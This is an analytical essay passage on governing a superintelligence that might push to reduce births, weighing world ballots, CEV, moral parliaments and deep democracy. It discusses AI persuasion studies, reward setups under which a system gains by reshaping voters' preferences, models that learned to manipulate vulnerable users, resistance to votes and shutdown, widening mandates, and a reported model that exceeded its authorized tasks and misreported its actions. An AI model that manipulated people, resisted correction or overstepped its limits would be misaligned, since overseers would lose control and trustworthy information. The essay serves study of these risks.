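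A decision that people cannot undo should require more agreement. Suppose a policy would do one unit of good a year for ten years if it is right, or one unit of harm a year if it is wrong, and people will find out which after one year, perhaps from a trial on an island. Let *p* be the chance that it is right. If they wait a year and then adopt the policy only if it is right, they gain 9*p* on average. If they adopt it now and can withdraw it after a year, they gain 10*p* − (1 − *p*), which is more than they gain by waiting when *p* is above 50 percent. If they adopt it now and cannot withdraw it, they gain 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is more only when *p* is above about 91 percent.

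The 91 percent is a degree of confidence, not a share of the vote, and a high quota is only a crude way to require confidence. On a value-laden question, a year's experience might teach people only whether they regret the choice, which is useful only if they can still act on that regret. Yudkowsky likewise wanted his system to leave options open wherever humanity's future decisions were unpredictable.

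Even V is not fully reversible. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if the payments cut births by 10 percent for five years, about 65 million fewer people would be born. Some couples would only have postponed having children, but others would have become too old. A cap with an expiry date has the same flaw in a worse form, because a woman who is 38 when a ten-year cap begins will probably be too old to have a child when it ends.

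If a technology made most people infertile, no later vote or expiry date could restore births. The rules could forbid the system to propose anything like this, or at least require it to show first, with a method that people could use without its help, that fertility would return.

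## Whether voters could judge the question and enforce the answer

Without a test of their own, people could not check the system's claim that fertility would return. They would have no such test for most of what they needed to know before voting on births, and would have to rely on the system. Even if they reached a sound decision, somebody would have to interpret it, and the system would have to comply.

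### What voters would take on trust

Suppose the system forecasts that option V, the voluntary payments, would reduce the world's population in 2100 from 10.2 billion to 9.5 billion. Almost nobody who votes will live to find out whether it was right. People could check its shorter forecasts, such as next year's births in Peru, but a system that is accurate about next year may still be wrong, or dishonest, about 2100. It could also mislead voters with correctly calculated forecasts, for example by making 200 from different reasonable assumptions and publishing only the ten that end in famine.

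Voters would probably also rely on the system to draw up the options, which would give it control over the agenda. The ballot's wording could affect the result too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference while answering a question instead of reporting one they already had. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. A ballot could describe V as paying people who have at most one child or as denying the payment to people who have a second. Organizers could test for this effect by giving each wording to a random half of the voters. If V won 58 percent under one wording and 47 percent under the other, many voters evidently had no settled view, and the organizers could hold off on adopting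 V.

A world ballot would also need translation into hundreds of languages, and even two versions can conflict. The English text of the Irish constitution lets a citizen run for president on reaching his "thirty-fifth year", which begins at 34, but the Irish text requires 35 completed years. In Ireland the Irish text prevails. A world ballot would also need one version to prevail, so most people would vote on a translation rather than the text that bound them.

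Voters can still judge the moral part of the question for themselves. They do not need a population model to decide whether it is wrong to pay poor people not to have children. But if they think it is only somewhat wrong, their votes will depend on how much good they expect the payments to do, and they need a forecast to estimate that.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

AI systems can already change people's political opinions in short conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. In between, most of them discussed the statement for about nine minutes with a language model that was trying to persuade them. Across 707 issues and 19 models, the conversations moved opinion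 by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62 percent of the time when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been mostly a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Extra training also raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, so a poorly funded referendum campaign could use such methods too.

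Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, then compared AI systems with human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. On ten issues of UK policy, the results were as follows:

| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
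|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation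 (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied.

Neither study measured votes, and a shift of 13 points on this scale does not mean that 13 percent of people changed sides. If everyone moved from 80 to 93, no votes would change, but if everyone moved from 45 to 58, a unanimous defeat could become a unanimous victory. The participants were also paid to have a long conversation with one persuader, whereas voters hear from both sides, ignore much of what they hear and may trust their friends more. The conversations were about ordinary policy, and people may be easier to persuade on that than on whether to have children. The 2025 experiments are most relevant to how accurate a campaign's claims would be, and the 2026 experiments to whether human opponents could match the system in a debate.

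The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. This is some reason to end the system's campaign several months before the vote. Ending it early would help less if people talked to the system every day about their health, work and families, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last. A superintelligence might also be far more persuasive than these models, unless there is a limit to how far any persuader can change people's views.

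### When the system gains by changing what voters want

Persuasion is a greater danger if the system is rewarded for winning approval. Designers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system's actions move the world from one state to another and a fixed reward function scores each step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the scores also depend on a person's "cognitive state" *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. A system that seeks people's approval at the time they give it maximizes the sum over all periods *t* of *R*<sub>*θ*ₜ</sub>(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), where *s* is the state of the world and *a* is the system's action.

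Suppose the public scores the system's policy on births once a year for two years. At first people would give 5 to a year under option N (no intervention) and 2 to a year in which the system promotes or runs option V. A year of promotion changes their minds, and afterward they would give 10 to either promoting V or running it. The totals depend on whose preferences count:

| Preferences used for scoring | Option N in both years | Promote V, then introduce it |
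|---|---|---|
| Those people have at the time | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Those they had at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Those they have at the end | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

A system that maximizes the approval voters give at the time will accept one bad year to create voters who are easier to please. If it maximized only the first year's score, it would leave people alone, because that scores 5 rather than 2. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, if people give higher scores on average after their preferences change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change them. But planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a system that maximizes only today's clicks may fill a page with clickbait and lose readers' trust later.

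Scoring by people's original preferences removes the gain in this example, but it could also lock those preferences in. A system that had learned Irish opinion on abortion in 1983 and kept serving it might have discouraged the change of mind that voters expressed in 2018. Serving original preferences can also change people. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original wish would push him to become a poet and keep him one after he came to hate it.

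They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. The most careful one allows a policy only if it rates at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have. In the example, promoting V fails this test because it scores 4 under people's original preferences, while inaction scores 10. The test works like a unanimity rule among a person's possible selves, and it favors the status quo as unanimity among voters does.

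The numbers would be the same whether the system manipulated voters or educated them, since the year of promotion could consist of lies or of true reports about a water shortage. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any change from how people's preferences would have developed without the system, so an honest briefing counts as influence, and a ban on influence would prohibit it. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI shapes preferences, so that changes rest on evidence, resist manipulation and have people's endorsement on reflection. This is a better target than no influence at all, but the endorsement can't come only from the people whose minds the system changed, because in the example they would rate the promotion 10 out of 10.

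Real language models can learn to exploit approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated users' feedback, and the models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when these were only 2 percent of the total. An obvious precaution is not to reward the system for winning votes or for high approval, but that would not be enough for Metzinger's system, which has its own reasons for seeking fewer births. It would still have a reason to change voters' minds, because a permission vote could block its plans.

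### What "no coercion in reproduction" would allow

If voters resist all this and approve a general rule of "no coercion in reproduction", the rule would clearly forbid the system from sterilizing people against their will, but it is much less clear what else it would forbid.

Suppose a village has 100 families, and the system offers a subsidy of $1,000 a year to each family that stops at one child. Sixty accept, and a $600 tax on every family covers the $60,000 cost. The families who accept end up $400 better off, and those who refuse end up $600 worse off. A $600 fine for having a second child would leave the refusers just as poor, and most people would call a fine coercive. If the system paid the subsidy out of wealth it had created itself, nobody would lose money, and the only remaining problem would be the pressure on poor families to accept.

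Default settings can matter just as much. Suppose the system runs the clinics and gives every sixteen-year-old girl a reversible contraceptive implant unless she declines. If 10 percent would always decline, 10 percent would always ask for an implant, and 80 percent would accept whatever the clinic normally does, the default determines whether the 80 percent get implants. Banning defaults isn't straightforward, because giving implants only on request is also a default. The clinic could instead ask each girl to choose, with neither option preselected, although the way it asked might influence her.

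The system could also withhold treatment. Suppose it can cure most infertility but offers the cure only to childless couples. It has not threatened anybody, but an infertile couple with one child are in much the same position as under a one-child cap. If "no coercion" obliged the system to treat everyone, however, a rule that seemed to restrain it would require it to run a worldwide fertility service.

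It also matters whether the rule limits the system's own conduct or gives it a goal. If the goal is to minimize coercion by anyone, the system might watch every household for husbands who pressure their wives, which would horrify many of the people who voted for the rule. If the rule limits only the system's conduct, the system can ignore these husbands, and their wives might reasonably feel that the rule had failed them.

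The vote count cannot settle a dispute over what an approved rule means. Suppose 80 percent of voters approve the sentence, 45 percent because they think it allows payments and 35 percent because they think it forbids them. The rule passes easily, but neither reading has majority support. The Irish amendment of 1983, which protected the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother", caused such a dispute. In 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that it permitted an abortion for a suicidal 14-year-old who was pregnant after a rape. Many of the amendment's supporters had not imagined this result. Later that year, voters rejected a proposal to exclude the risk of suicide as a ground for abortion.

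Irish voters had human judges to interpret their words and could respond to the judges' rulings in another vote. A world electorate would need both the judges and the chance to vote again. Its ballot could also include about two dozen worked examples, such as the implant and the $1,000 payment, so that people approved the rule and its main applications together. If the examples did not cover a measure, the system could treat it as forbidden until a human court allowed it. If the system faced thousands of such cases a day, the court would soon fall behind, and people would be tempted to let the system rule on its own conduct.

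### Rost's six tests

A court ruling would matter only if the system obeyed it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost assesses a superintelligence with a limited role in government. Humans may override or dissolve this role and must renew it periodically. He assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate. He then applies six tests, and treats failure on any one of them as enough to reject the arrangement:

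| Test | Main question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement meet a defensible standard for the right to rule? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what the system does, make it justify itself and impose penalties? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct the system or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is debatable |
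| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power over them? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where more local bodies cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Could society cope if it failed? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself and so would occur however people built the system. Legitimacy fails because citizens could not follow the system's reasons. He distinguishes opacity, in which people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, in which they could see everything and still not understand it. Better tools could fix only opacity. Non-domination fails because the usual remedies, restricting a body's mandate or replacing its officials, do not remove a power that comes from being far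 more capable than everyone else. He argues that philosophers have yet to work out what either standard requires when rulers and subjects do not have comparable minds.

He also warns that separate safeguards could fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to face a legislature that can change its mandate. If three independent safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. But if all three depend on the overseers understanding what the system is doing, and the overseers fail to understand it 10 percent of the time, all three fail together once in 10 cases.

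One objection is that a ruler defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail the tests of democratic theory. Rost replies that his tests are not rigged, because they give varied results for courts, central banks and other existing institutions. This only partly answers the objection, since none of those institutions is superhuman. His finding on legitimacy also seems too sweeping when applied to decisions about births, since voters could follow Metzinger's argument even if they could not follow the forecasts behind option V. A worldwide vote would give the system a democratic mandate it otherwise lacks, but as Rost notes, that mandate would exist in name only if people could not contest what the system then does.

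### Why a vote without corrigibility is only advice

A vote changes what happens only when the voters and the system disagree. If the voters reject option V and the system introduces it anyway, the vote was only advisory. The vote is binding only if the system complies even when it thinks the voters are wrong, or if people can force it to comply. Metzinger's system expects to disagree with the voters, so its corrigibility would matter more than any feature of the vote.

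Rost finds no proven way to guarantee that the system would obey the vote. Designers could make it value human correction, but that would require solving the alignment problem. They could try to build constraints that no amount of intelligence can overcome, but nobody has demonstrated any for a superintelligence. A system too weak to resist would no longer be superintelligent. Rost adds that a system might choose to accept limits because it values people's trust. This would be hard to rely on, because a system that needs trust to govern may need it less once its rule is established.

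Researchers have also tried to remove the system's reason to resist. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of value, by its own standard, if it continues and none if someone stops it. If its designers credit it with 10 units for being stopped, it loses nothing by complying. But it then has no reason to keep the off switch working either, and if the designers set the credit at 11, it would gain by getting itself stopped.

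Developers already have trouble keeping much weaker systems within limits. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release after tests in which the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks and sometimes misreported its actions.

In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that debates about whose values an AI should follow are premature. They call the question "moot" because nobody can get any particular goals into an AI, and they expect a superintelligence built now to kill everyone, whatever values its makers intended. They would therefore stop the rush to superintelligence now with an international ban, and discuss later what to do with a safe one. They fear that having that discussion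 too early makes superintelligence look like a prize and encourages countries to race for it.

They are right that a ballot cannot bind a system whose goals nobody can reliably set. Their claim that developers cannot instill any particular goals is more disputed, since developers do shape how current models behave, though not reliably. The two questions are also harder to separate than they suggest. People asked to permit a superintelligence might reasonably refuse until they knew what limits it would have and who would set them. Still, the argument is a good reason for any first worldwide vote to be on whether to build the system at all. Enforcing the result would still be difficult, but voters would need to control companies and governments rather than a superintelligence.

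### Advisers, rival systems and public trials

Independent advisers could check the system's claims before voters heard them. If the system made 10,000 claims, 1 percent of them false, advisers who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one falsehood. But if the whole case for V depended on one false claim, they would have only a 3 percent chance of finding that claim with the same random check. They would do better to check the claims that mattered most, if they could identify those claims without the system's help.

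Advisers could also enforce rules on campaigning. The result with the slowed-down AI suggests limiting the length and speed of the system's messages. But in that experiment the limits only made the AI about as persuasive as coached debaters, who moved opinion by nearly 10 points. Similar limits would reduce the system's advantage over human opponents but still leave it considerable influence over voters.

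A rival superintelligence might find errors that human advisers would miss. If one system argued for V and another for N, each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But voters might reward the more persuasive system instead of the more accurate one, so the rivals should probably report first to human judges with time to check their claims. Two systems from the same developer might share blind spots. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even when both sides have equally good AI, the companies that supply it gain power because they can decide which positions their models argue for. The systems could even agree on something that people would reject, such as a larger role for AI in government.

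Public trials would replace some of the argument with evidence. People could try V on an island and see how many families took the money, whether husbands pressured their wives to accept it and whether births fell. But the trial would have to be large. An island of 10,000 people might have about 160 births a year, and chance alone would move that number by about 13 from year to year. A 10 percent drop, or 16 births, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Ten such islands would have about 1,600 births a year, with chance variation of about 40, so a 10 percent drop, or 160 births, would be much easier to detect.

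It would take much longer to learn whether couples were having fewer children or only having them later. A trial also cannot show that a system will behave the same way once it has more power. Nor could its results establish whether paying people to have fewer children is right. The islanders would also need to consent to the trial, which means a smaller vote with many of the same problems.

### Narrow mandates and the power to revoke

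People could limit what they ask the system to do, for example by letting it forecast births but not write the ballot, run the clinics or judge disputes. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results. Those areas would include predicting next year's births but not deciding how many people there should be. A narrow mandate might therefore let the system advise on V while human officials run it.

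Narrow mandates tend to widen. Rost describes how legislatures hand more work to a system that does it well, how people approve its emergency interventions afterward, and how problems cross the boundary of its mandate. A system that forecasts births might next plan schools, then housing, and end up controlling much of what families can afford. Rost proposes independent review of the boundaries, but the review has to be binding. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected that a proposed law exceeded the Union's proper role. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but it cited a lack of political support, and the rules would have let it keep the proposal despite the objections.

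Human institutions would also need the power to end the arrangement. Suppose there are five of them, each with a 10 percent chance of coming under the system's influence. If all five must agree to stop the system, the chance that at least one will block them is 41 percent. If any one can stop it, the system would have to influence all five to prevent a shutdown, and the chance of that is 1 in 100,000. However, letting any one institution stop the system would lead to more mistaken shutdowns. If each institution wrongly suspends the system in 2 percent of years, at least one will do so in almost 10 percent of years. That seems acceptable for option V if a suspension only delays payments. The calculation assumes that influence over one institution makes influence over the others no more likely, which would be false if the system used the same arguments on all of them.

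Roman dictators had great power but a term of six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the crisis. Rost thinks dictators showed such restraint partly because they were only somewhat more powerful than the people around them and had to live among those people afterward. A superintelligence might not face that pressure, so its mandate should expire unless people renew it, and people must be able to stop it without relying on abilities that only it has.

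People would also have to be able to live without the system. If it ran the hospitals, voters might keep it in power because switching it off would kill patients. Human staff could run the hospitals without it for two weeks each year to keep up their skills and find out what they could no longer do. Some patients might get worse care during those weeks, and people would have to decide whether being able to dismiss the system was worth that.

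## Replacing the ballot with an estimate of what people would want

A voter who believes a false forecast, or falls for a clever campaign, may vote for something she doesn't want. If a superintelligence understood people well enough, it could skip the ballot and estimate what they would choose if they made no such mistakes. Low turnout, forged ballots and missing identity papers would no longer matter, but the decision would rest on the system's estimate instead of votes people had actually cast.

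The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Yudkowsky put forward in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligence.

### Decisions and volitions

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's decision. Fred's volition is what he would want if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B. Similarly, a woman might vote for option C, the binding cap, only because she believes a false report of a coming famine. Her decision is C, but her volition may well be N, no intervention.

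Missing facts are only one of the things CEV would correct. The system would estimate what people would want under four conditions:

- **If they knew more.** The woman learns that the famine report is false.
- **If they thought faster.** She sees at once what she would otherwise have seen after a week's thought.
- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but he really just hates Steve. If Fred would be horrified by this motive once his hatred faded, the system leaves the killing out of his volition.
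- **If they had grown up farther together.** People change their minds by talking to one another, so the system would estimate the results of those conversations too.

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how an estimate can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability. A man might have a 50 percent chance of wanting a second child after reflection, and no amount of computing would settle it. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would regret having the child and would also regret not having it. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to her as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard it explained, at a medium distance she would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find her own volition incomprehensible. If spread and muddle are too great, the system should leave the question open, call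 a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky thinks people should act on an estimate of what a friend would want only if the friend would readily agree with it once it was explained. He argues that people are bad at making such estimates and too fond of interfering for their friends' own good, so if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks different precautions suit an AI system, which might make more reliable estimates. Even if it did, people would have no way to check an estimate they couldn't yet understand.

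### Why 60 percent can lose to 10

CEV acts where many people's volitions strongly agree, but Yudkowsky says this is not a simple majority vote. A strong, unmuddled preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV) gives no formula for weighing preferences, but a crude one would multiply each side's percentage share of the population by the strength of its preference and by that preference's clarity, from 0 to 1. If 60 percent favor a cap on reproduction with strength 1 and clarity 0.5, their side scores 30. If 10 percent oppose it with strength 5 and clarity 1, they score 50, and the cap fails. Quadratic voting has a similar aim, but voters show how much they care by spending credits. Under CEV the system would infer this from models of their minds, which would prevent exaggeration but make the result hard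 to contest. Someone would still have to decide how heavily to discount a muddled preference.

None of this guarantees protection for minorities. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 percent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He refuses to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the system, because he thinks that would amount to taking over the world and that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He guesses that humanity's volition would add a bill of rights itself.

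He also considers giving each person's own volition control over that person's life. He rejects this as a starting point because a collective process can later hand control to individuals, whereas individuals acting separately could not redesign the process. That is a fair point about flexibility, but it makes a couple's freedom to have a third child depend on what everyone else would want on reflection. A protected sphere is meant to prevent that dependence.

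### Real votes and a last judge

Yudkowsky thinks direct votes are a bad idea for now because people's decisions conflict with their volitions. As people become wiser, the conflict would shrink, and their actual votes could increasingly determine the result. But the system would judge when people had become wise enough, and if it judged wrongly, they could not overrule it by voting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) obsolete two days after writing it, and left both the original argument and the correction in the text. He had been treating CEV as a description of a good society, but he meant it only as a first step that asks what people want next. The answer might be a constitution, a legislature or no superintelligence at all. On that reading, extrapolated humanity could decide that real people should vote on births.

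A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before anyone irrevocably started the process. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this was necessary, and he saw a serious drawback in it, since a judge from our time could veto a monstrous outcome but could also veto one that was morally better than we are. An American from 1800 might be horrified by the America of 2000, and Yudkowsky suggested that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

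Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains why the judge should answer only yes or no. Programmers who could examine the outcome in detail would be tempted to adjust the process until they liked the result. Yudkowsky therefore imagines a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

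Arbital also suggests a second check, by the people who contributed to the project:

1. The system extrapolates everyone's volition.
2. It extrapolates the contributors' volition, which may approve or reject the first result but not amend it.
3. If they reject it, the system extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's will that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
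4. The contributors' volition approves or rejects this second result, and if it rejects that too, the system shuts down.

This might stop a selfish majority, but it gives a few developers and funders a veto that the rest of humanity lacks. If they would all reject a world with fewer births, for example, they could block option V (voluntary incentives) no matter how many other people would want it on reflection.

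The later account is also much more cautious about when to use CEV. It describes the goal as far too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence, and recommends that rival groups agree in advance to use it for a later one. People who disagree about births might agree to follow an extrapolation before anyone knows its result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment to measure it. Those who expected the result to favor them would agree most easily, and some of them would be wrong about the result.

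### Births under CEV

Metzinger's system treats people's attachment to existence as a bias. CEV would first estimate whether people would want to lose that attachment. Fred would want to lose his hatred of Steve, but most people probably would not want to lose their love of life or their wish for children, in which case births would continue. If humanity were evenly divided after reflection, there would be no strong agreement to act on, and births would also continue.

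The hard case is when nearly everyone alive would vote against ending births, even though they would accept it after a thousand years of reflection. A permission vote would stop the system, but coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might not. Yudkowsky's original rule, that taking an action requires more agreement than stopping it, favors letting births continue, but his correction would let strong enough agreement rewrite that rule.

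The estimate also depends on whose wishes are extrapolated. Arbital includes everyone now alive, even infants and tribes that have never heard of AI, but leaves out the dead and other animals. The living could still decide, on reflection, to take them into account. The same reasoning would leave out people who do not exist yet, so their interests would count only as far as the living came to care about them.

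Tomasik objects in *CEV* that any such boundary already inserts the designer's values. Like Gloor, he thinks that different ways of extrapolating the same minds could produce very different results. People who have thought long and hard about abortion still disagree about it, and he doubts that further reflection would reconcile them all.

Tomasik gives great weight to preventing suffering, and he worries that extrapolated humanity would spread life through the universe however much it suffered. Most people fear the reverse, so a parent worried about an end to births could distrust the same estimate he does. In an update for 2013–2014, Tomasik became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV, because cooperation means giving up some of what you want so that you don't end up with nothing.

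### A parliament of moral views

The moral parliament makes the bargaining explicit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched it in 2009 as a way for one person to decide what to do when she is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

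For a decision about all of humanity, seats could instead be proportional to the number of people who hold each view. If Metzinger's system were 95 percent confident in anti-natalism but only 1 percent of people were anti-natalists, they would have 95 of 100 seats if the system assigned seats by its own credence, and one seat if it assigned them by population.

Under ordinary majority voting, a bare majority could ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord therefore discuss "proportional chances voting", which, like random dictatorship, gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. To avoid leaving the outcome to chance, Bostrom suggested letting the delegates believe the vote is a lottery, and bargain accordingly, but always choosing the option with the most votes. This works only if the delegates are imaginary, because real voters would find out that the vote was not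 a lottery.

Suppose that in the electorate split 35, 33 and 32 among N, V and C, everyone scores their favorite 10 and their last choice 0, while N supporters give their second choice 8 and the others give theirs 5. The lottery is then worth about 6.1 points to N supporters, 4.9 to V supporters and 5.0 to C supporters. Each option is some group's last choice, so none of them gives every group more than the lottery does.

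But the delegates could draft a fourth option. The C supporters dislike V because the payments put most pressure on the poor, so the new option might offer payments that rise with income. If the three groups score it 7, 8 and 6, all of them prefer it to the lottery. Delegates can also trade votes across subjects. The single anti-natalist delegate could support other delegates' plans for roads and schools in return for free contraception and better pain relief, which would achieve more than losing every vote on births by 99 to 1.

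### The leverage of a bad threat

A parliament like this can also give power to people who want to harm others, because bargainers compare any deal with what will happen if they fail to agree. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this danger in Bostrom's original proposal, where the fallback is a random dictator.

Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. An ordinary person values a good future at 1, nothing at 0 and that hell at −100. If the delegates cannot agree, she has a 99 percent chance of the good future and a 1 percent chance of the hell, which is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to her, slightly worse than nothing. She would therefore do better to give the malicious 1 percent every resource in the universe, as long as they promised not to hurt her.

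Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

People can have this leverage without malice. A kind anti-natalist who became dictator might end all births painlessly. If other people regarded that as 100 times as bad as a good future is good, then by the same arithmetic, anti-natalists making up 1 percent of the population could demand almost anything in return for letting births continue.

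One reply is to disregard wishes to harm others, but anti-natalists and their opponents each accuse the other side of supporting harm. Another is to give special weight to each person's preferences about her own life, so that nobody could gain bargaining power by threatening her. This would put a protected sphere inside the parliament. It would stop the people who want a hell and protect a couple from a cap, though anti-natalists would still object on the child's behalf.

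A third reply is to choose a different fallback, but this choice can decide the outcome too. Suppose two groups of equal size rate three futures from 0 to 10:

| Future | People who want births to continue | Anti-natalists |
|---|---|---|
| Births continue as now | 10 | 0 |
| Births continue, but the system redesigns human brains to end severe suffering | 9 | 6 |
| Births end | 0 | 10 |

The second future is close to Metzinger's "Scenario 2" and looks like a good compromise, but whether both sides accept it depends on the fallback, meaning what happens if they don't agree. The side that is happy with the fallback has the stronger position. If the fallback is a coin toss between the other two futures, each side expects 5 points, and both gain from the compromise. If the fallback is that births continue as now, the first group would lose a point by agreeing, so it has no reason to. If the fallback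 is an end to births, the anti-natalists would lose 4 points by agreeing, so they refuse.

Economists often use John Nash's bargaining rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over a fallback outcome. If the fallback is the coin toss, the compromise has gains of 4 and 1, so its product is 4. But the rule doesn't determine the fallback, so the designer has to choose it. A designer who treated the present situation as a neutral fallback would give one side a veto, even if the design never mentioned births.

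### Deep democracy

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, describes a broader ideal called "deep democracy", which means aligning advanced AI to a process that is sensitive to all of every person's values and how much they care about each one. He presents it as the next best option for people who cannot align an AI to their own values or who think it would be wrong to try. He warns that if everyone tried to align AI to their own values, they would race to build it as fast as possible and destroy a great deal of value in the process.

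Tyler John claims that under deep democracy, everyone's values would have some place in the long-term future, even values that hardly anyone shares. He also sees it as a hedge against moral error. Suppose one use of resources is a thousand times better than any other, but only 2 percent of people recognize this. If they control 2 percent of the resources, the total value is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 21, compared with 1 if the majority controls everything. Choosing a dictator at random would give the same value on average, but with a 98 percent chance of getting only 1.

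The argument works best when people can divide what they disagree about. Setting aside one planet for large families and another for people who want no children would satisfy many on both sides. It would not satisfy an anti-natalist who thinks every birth wrongs the child, because she would consider births on the other planet just as bad. She wants fewer births or gentler lives, while a person who regards each birth as a blessing wants more births. Two groups whose wishes are exactly opposed have nothing to trade unless they also care about something else.

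Critics have asked what this idea offers that trade doesn't. People already exchange things they value less for things they value more, without a central process for working out what everyone wants, and redistributing wealth would let poor people trade on better terms. This objection seems right for much of what people want, but it is less convincing for births, because rich people could pay poor people not to have children, which is the part of option V that troubles people most.

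A deeper complaint is that "sensitive to everyone's values" is hard to oppose until someone specifies the procedure. A working version must set a fallback, compare how much different people care, and decide who takes part. People who would have won under another procedure will then notice what they have lost. John's ideal is useful for judging such procedures and rightly counts against a bare majority vote on C, but it does not determine which one to use.

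### Simulated deliberation

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a more practical proposal in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). Small groups of people would deliberate on value-laden questions, and developers would train a language model to imitate their discussions. The model could then simulate how a varied group would deliberate on a new question. Leike described this as building toward CEV with language models. Unlike CEV, it stays close to conversations people could really have, and people could read the simulated discussion.

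A model that simulates an assembly's verdicts might consider 10,000 questions a day, which no human assembly could do. Organizers could check it by putting 100 of the questions to real groups. If the simulated and real verdicts matched 90 times, the true rate of agreement for similar questions would probably lie between about 83 and 94 percent. That might be good enough for setting a clinic's opening hours, but an error rate of one in ten would be alarming for decisions about births. Agreement on easy questions would also be weak evidence of agreement on hard ones.

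In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

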